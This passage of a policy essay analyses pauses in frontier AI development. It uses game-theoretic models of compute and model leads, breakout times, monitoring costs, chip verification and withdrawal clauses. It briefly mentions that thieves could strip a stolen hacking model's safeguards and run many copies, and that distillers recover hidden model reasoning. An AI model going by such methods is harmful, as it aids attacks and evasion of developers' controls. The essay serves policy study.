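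P can recover from losing its chip supply if it reacts early. Suppose H cuts off all new chips in month 12, when H draws level with P. P then has four times its original stock of chips and needs almost 16 months to finish the work. In Gan's main case, P would have to restart by about month 32 to finish first, but could wait until about month 46 if its supply were uninterrupted. P could still deter an attack with weapons that don't depend on its place in the AI race, although deterrence works less well against sabotage that looks like an accident.

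Gan's model already includes the speed-up that H's own AI would give its research, since research becomes ten times as productive between the first milestone and the last. This speed-up doesn't change who finishes first, because P gets the same help when it reaches the same capability and both sides have to pass the same milestones. The order would change if H's AI also helped it get more chips. If H's chip stock doubled every three months instead of every six from month 12 onwards, H would finish in about month 35, before P had restarted. AI would have to transform chip production very quickly for H's stock to grow that fast.

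Stealing the weights of P's last model would close the model gap but not the compute gap. In Gan's main case, if H stole the weights on the first day of the halt, it would finish in month 47 instead of month 48. H would match P's last model most of a year sooner, but its research is so slow in those early months that the head start would hardly matter later.

The same theft could be disastrous if H used existing models to attack. H would immediately have P's best hacking model, and could remove the model's safeguards and run as many copies as H's chips allowed. P's larger chip stock would help only if P was already using it for defence.

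Stealing research secrets could do more to change who finishes first. ChinaTalk lists spies who steal secrets or weights among the ways Chinese companies benefit from following American ones. If the follower's research runs at 13 rather than 25 percent because its methods are worse, stealing P's methods and code could make up the difference. A follower that stole them when it drew level would finish in about month 39, slightly ahead of P. H could also steal P's final model soon after P built it, so that P gained only a short advantage from finishing first. P's ability to restart therefore protects it against losing a long race to a poorer rival, provided it can keep its secrets and survive an attack. It protects P much less while H is ahead.

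### The threats and the leads compared

| Threat | Model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with existing models | Very important in the field of the attack, including unreleased models | Limits the number of attacks and of defensive copies, but idle chips don't help | No help during the attack |
| Temporary advantage used before a restart | Determines what the holdout can do while it is ahead | Useful to the participant mainly for defence until it restarts | Very important, especially the restart delay |
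| First arrival at AI that automates AI research | Minor if the milestone is distant, large if it is near | Very important, if the participant keeps adding chips | Very important, if the participant restarts in time |
| Lasting advantage from wide deployment | Very important if AI speeds up its own development | Very important, if the chips are in use and income pays for more | Helps limit the holdout's technology lead before it compounds |

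## What the three leads imply for the design of a pause

The three leads protect against different threats, so a government designing a pause has to know how the pause would affect each lead. The table is from the perspective of P, which pauses while H does not.

| Form of pause | Model lead | Compute lead | Resumption capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Preserves the internal lead but hides it, because public tests cover only older models | Preserves it | Preserves it, because training never stops |
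| Halt on large training runs | Erodes it once P has released its finished models | Preserves it while P's companies keep buying chips | Preserves most of it but hides it, because small experiments don't show up in public models |
| Cap on compute | Erodes it, at a speed that depends on how much research fits under the cap | Erodes it if the cap covers purchases; a cap on use preserves it but leaves chips idle | Preserves teams and methods, but a cap on purchases slows progress after a restart |
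| Ban on capability research | Erodes it, though H also has fewer new methods to copy | Preserves it while P's companies keep buying chips for customers | Erodes it, because teams lose practice and ideas go untested |

If every country able to build frontier models joined a pause and kept to it, none would lose its model lead. Governments would then worry mainly about a breakout, a secret advance by a state that has promised to pause.

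### When one country slows down alone

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down without an agreement. It starts from a lag of six to seven months, or two months more counting the models that American companies hold back. It estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months, excluding the models held back, if China couldn't follow closely behind the United States. ChinaTalk calls following closely "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding in another's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, cheaper training data and ideas picked up at parties in San Francisco.

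ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. The first limits what companies may use, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but not all, partly because capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. A company can therefore give up a large share of its chips and lose fairly little capability. The table roughly estimates the lost lead, using the 3.25 months per doubling of compute that the Institute for Progress's estimates imply.

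| Cut in American research compute | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| Seven eighths | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

The last column assumes that drafting always recovers half the lead. If drafting instead always had the same effect as quadrupling China's chips, a cut of three quarters would wipe out the American lead. So ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on drafting becoming less useful as the gap closes, which is likely. The table also leaves out the better methods that American researchers would miss by running fewer experiments.

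In the second kind of slowdown, American companies keep building models but test them for longer before release. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting, or learning from released American models, is worth about six months to China. If American companies held every model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk thinks the true gap would probably hold and might even widen.

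In the running example, suppose P delays every release by six months and H, which gets four fifths of its speed from copying, can copy only public models. Under Gan's constant-speed formula, P's lead in public models, which is the lead leaderboards measure, shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.3 in the first six months, then slowly recovers as P starts releasing again. P's internal lead grows from 7.5 points to 9.8 by month 6 and almost 14 by month 18, and eventually approaches 15. P would lose much of this gain if H stole an unreleased model or the methods behind it.

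ChinaTalk doubts that American companies' own defences will be enough to end distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest answers. OpenAI reports that its own testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts before the new defences and in under 1 percent afterwards. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

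Chinese companies appear to have copied most in programming, where they are closest to American companies, according to ChinaTalk. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Chinese companies in February 2026 came from a MiniMax campaign focused on programming by AI agents. An Alibaba campaign disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. Programming skill helps a model attack computer systems and build its successor. An average lead of six or seven months may therefore overstate how far ahead the United States is in the skills that make a pause attractive.

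The new American restrictions may not all affect Chinese companies at the same time. Kyle Chan, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects limits on distillation to have an effect first, because they apply to the later training that companies use to update existing models. Limits on rented chips should matter more for the next generation of models, which needs large pre-training runs. Under American guidance of 1 December, some foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on such data centres than other Chinese developers do. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and that computing power available in China could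 not make up the shortfall.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that such restrictions can preserve a lead. It argues that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. It also notes that four of the six most-used models on the platform OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. Most measurements show a lag longer than two or three months, and popularity partly reflects low prices. But the trend is still a reason not to rely on chip controls alone. The gap would also narrow if Chinese companies made up for scarce chips by copying American models, in which case an American slowdown would slow them too.

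ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China. It expects American companies to lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. Its argument is strongest for release delays and moderate limits on compute. It is weaker for a complete halt, because the follower's own research would eventually close any gap.

### When both sides stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI give the most detailed plan for a long mutual pause in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That figure may be too low, because it seems to treat a measured lag as the time needed to catch up. Either way, they would want countries beyond the United States and China to join, because they expect the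 next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if only those two stopped.

In a mutual pause, a state that can resume development quickly can answer a rival's breakout, which makes breaking the agreement less attractive to the rival. But the state could use the same chips and engineers for its own breakout, and its rival knows this. If both sides keep buying chips during the pause, a breakout also gets faster every month.

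Gan models a leader and a follower whose compute doubles every six months while both are paused. A follower that breaks out of the pause on the first day needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen model. If it waits a year, it needs 8.61 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.74. The capability gap is the same on all three dates, so an inspector who looked only at the models would not see that after two years the leader had lost more than half of its time to respond.

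The catch-up time falls more steeply for a follower that copies nothing. If it starts with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and doubles its stock every six months, after 24 months it has as much compute as the leader had when the pause began. Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion then gives a catch-up time of 4.4 months, compared with 13.4 months at the start.

### What monitoring would have to achieve

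Gan's model of the agreement asks when monitoring is strong enough to deter a breakout and still cheap enough for both states to accept. Each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring produces m findings a month on average during a breakout. If the other state has w months to respond, the chance that it learns of the breakout in time is

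1 − e^(−mw)

A state caught in time ends up in the open race. Breaking out is therefore no better than keeping the pause if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With less time to respond, the states need more monitoring.

Each state must also prefer the agreement to racing, even with monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring within that limit can be strong enough only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. In the table, the follower's catch-up time is also the leader's response window, assuming the leader can restart immediately.

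| Month in which a breakout starts | Response window | Findings a month needed | Payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would cost either state more than the agreement is worth to it, so both would do better in an open race.

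The month 18.9 figure comes from illustrative payoffs, so it is not a forecast of how long an agreement would last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until at least month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If it cost twice as much, the states would never sign. The finding that growing chip stocks shorten the response window is more reliable, because it holds whatever the payoffs.

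Restart delays also shorten the workable pause. If the leader needs one month to restart, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date moves to month 10.9. A team that can restart quickly therefore helps sustain the agreement, while growing chip stockpiles on both sides undermine it.

Deterring a breakout is also much easier than preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the states are willing to pay for. A government that regards a successful breakout as a catastrophe would want far cheaper or better monitoring before signing.

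Agreements between near equals are even harder to sustain. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up, which is less than the critical window on the first day. If the two are also equal in capability, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. For that case, Gan assumes that a breakout becomes decisive only after a certain amount of progress. If that amount is 12 months of progress at full speed, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if it is six months, the agreement cannot start. Chip controls that keep a rival weak might therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, though they might also make the rival less willing to sign.

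### Whether a threat to restart is believable

Monitoring does not deter a breakout if the state that discovers it would rather keep waiting than restart development. In Gan's example, restarting is worth it. The restarting state recovers half of strategic control, and that half is worth 1.2 after allowing for the danger of the race. In return, the state pays 0.6 more in development costs and loses another 0.2 because two racing states are more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

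The comparison changes if governments believe a race would be very dangerous. The example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40 percent. With the other values unchanged, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds about 53 percent. In Gan's simulation of AI development, the chance is 80 percent for a race that starts immediately, so the leader would not restart, and the follower could break out without fear of a response. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline monitoring cost, an agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

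A pause can also fail to last when AI is less dangerous. In a milder scenario, a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart in response to cheating is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Governments have to fear AI enough to want a pause, but not so much that they would never carry out the threat to end it.

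In Gan's game, the only response to a breakout is to restart, but real governments have other options. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions and, if those failed, allow states to disrupt the offending project by other means. A government can threaten these measures without having to join a race it considers deadly. But the threats may be hard to carry out against a nuclear power, and the two countries most important to the agreement both have nuclear weapons.

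### Chips

Chip purchases are good for a leader that pauses alone, as Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt showed, but bad for an agreement between rivals. The table shows how much these purchases shorten the breakout time for a follower that copies nothing, is six months behind and has a sixteenth of the leader's compute. The first row uses Gan's formula, and the other rows apply the same assumptions to slower growth.

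| Growth of the follower's chip stock | Breakout on the first day | Breakout after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 13.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 16 months | 8.9 months |
| None, even after the breakout begins | 20.3 months | 20.3 months |

Slower growth would therefore help a mutual pause considerably. By month 60, the figure in the first row would fall to less than three weeks. Probably no one would double their chips ten times while model development was paused, but a pause of several years would still need to address chip purchases.

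A cap would limit service to customers and leave the participants with fewer chips if a holdout later forced them to restart. A compromise would be to permit growth only in line with customer demand, but inspectors would then have to judge how much of that demand was real. A cap also works best if it covers the secret chips that a state would use after breaking out of the pause, and those are the hardest to count.

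### Research

Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips but prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily carry out a prohibited run.

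Their agreement would also ban research on more capable general AI, for three reasons. First, better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of three each year, they estimate. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Second, progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Third, researchers might find an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, and then counting chips would no longer help.

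The ban would deliberately reduce participants' capacity to resume, since they would restart with few new methods. It would also protect the pause from states outside it, which could otherwise use any method that leaked. Inspectors can't count ideas, so Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do the banned research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

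Allowing small experiments would be easier to enforce and would keep teams in practice, but researchers could use them to study better methods, so the computing threshold would have to fall every year to have the same effect. If it stayed fixed, AI development would gradually resume.

### Safety work for the teams

Participants could keep their engineers busy with safety research, much as some nuclear test specialists kept up their skills on related projects. Gan examines an agreement that commits both states to equal amounts of safety research. In a 36-month pause, this commitment lowers the simulated chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional reduction to the agreement game makes cooperation more valuable, which shortens the critical window from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

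In Gan's model, safety research never makes anyone's AI systems more capable. In practice, safety and capability research overlap, and an engineer who trains models for safety experiments will also be better prepared to resume capability work. That readiness is useful to a state that wants to deter a breakout, but a government planning to halt for decades could see it as a way of staying ready to resume the race.

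### Leaving with four months' notice

A pause that states can leave openly gives them less reason to cheat. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that any party be able to withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten it. The recommendation is for an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training compute, while some weaker states remain outside.

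The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a state outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest planned data centre with a gigawatt of power will take 12 months, but one company has built a frontier facility in about four. If the notice period is no longer than about four months, the parties can be free to restart by the time the outsider is able to begin its training run. Finke warns that smaller facilities might take less time to build.

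A four-month notice period would be rather short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. But even four months could be too long if another party breaks out. If a breakout takes 5.74 months, as in Gan's main case after two years, the notice period would leave about seven weeks to discover it and prepare to train. If it takes 4.4 months, less than two weeks would remain. An agreement could avoid this by letting a state respond immediately to a proven violation and keeping the notice period for other cases.

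Finke's proposed agreement would end after five years unless the parties agreed on the conditions for relaxing its limits or extended it by two years. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies would know when to have their chips, staff and plans ready. If they expected the pause to end on time, they could prepare to rush ahead, which would make the first months afterwards more dangerous. Raising the training limit in steps, as Finke envisages, would reduce this risk.

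### Checking declared chips

All these designs depend on knowing where chips are and how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory on rather than searching for secret data centres, since developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They would need fewer visits if chips reported their own location, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

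It is harder to prove that a known data centre is not carrying out a large run. One method is for the operator to record what its chips have done and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors check the record, partly by repeating some of the work. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.1 million H100-hours at a quarter of peak speed, while a site with 100,000 H100s provides 73 million a month. Inspectors would have to account for about 98.5 percent of that time to rule out such a run within the month, and for more if the operator could spread the run over a year.

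Another method limits the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. The group could still run models for customers, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. It would suit a mutual pause because each state could keep using its chips, and inspectors could watch the equipment that a state would have to alter to prepare for a breakout. Removing the limits would also delay a state responding to a breakout, so the parties would have to rehearse the removal.

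Most of the methods in that study still needed years of research when it appeared in November 2024. Inspectors can substitute for some of the missing technology if governments give them enough access, but that access may expose military or commercial secrets.

### Keeping or dismantling the capacity to restart

Gan gives the clearest argument for keeping the capacity to resume. If neither side can respond when the other breaks the pause, neither has a reason to trust the other's promise. Finke argues that a state that can leave when its circumstances change is more likely to join and less likely to cheat, but would recommend a withdrawal clause only because a state outside the agreement might build frontier AI. Anthropic, by contrast, defends a large compute lead because it wants democracies to be well ahead of China by 2028.

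Shutting down existing AI chips and the industry that makes them would give other countries far longer to intervene if a state abandoned the agreement. That state might build dangerous AI quickly if the chips still existed, whereas rebuilding could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own plan, but they still choose to keep the chips because they want people to go on benefiting from existing AI and trust strong verification and enforcement to stop a rogue state. They would dismantle much of the research effort instead.

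Whether to dismantle the capacity to restart depends largely on how long the pause has to last and who stays outside it. For a pause of a year or two with a capable holdout, dismantling would be reckless, since the participants could not rebuild in time. For a pause of decades that includes every state able to make advanced chips, keeping the capacity protects participants less and less while making a breakout faster. Dismantling would also have to be mutual and well verified, because a state that secretly kept a few tens of thousands of chips would gain the most if everyone else complied.

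### When to review the pause or restart

The parties could agree in advance on what they would measure and which results would oblige them to meet.

| Indicator | Reason for a review | Reason to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Time a breakout would take | It approaches the time needed to detect one and restart | Inspectors prove a breakout and other penalties can't stop it in time |
| A holdout's chips | It has enough for a run at the agreed limit | It is building the data centre and refuses to join |
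| A holdout's best model in a dangerous field | It improves faster than the parties had forecast | Its remaining gap is no larger than the progress it will make during the restart delay |
| Unexplained chip-hours | They would be enough for a forbidden run | None without further evidence |
| Progress in safety | Researchers report that they have met the agreed conditions | The parties accept the evidence and raise the limit in steps |

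Breakouts have to be detected faster as chips accumulate. At the start of Gan's pause, a breakout takes 12 months, so detecting it within ten would be soon enough. A year into the pause, ten months would be too slow, because the follower would catch up in 8.61 months.

To keep a holdout's model from overtaking its own, P must decide to restart while its lead is at least H's monthly progress multiplied by P's restart delay. In the running example, H gains 0.625 points a month. If P needs six months to restart, it must decide by month 6, when H is still 3.75 points behind. If P can restart in one month, it can wait until month 11. P may also let H pass if it is concerned only about the longer race and has enough chips to win it.

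It is harder to write conditions for ending a pause on the grounds that AI has become safer. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a field of safety research with years of successes and a consensus that its methods work. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness as the most accurate condition, though only moderately easy to verify. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to check, but it would be weak evidence about models not yet built, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could deliberately cause an accident.
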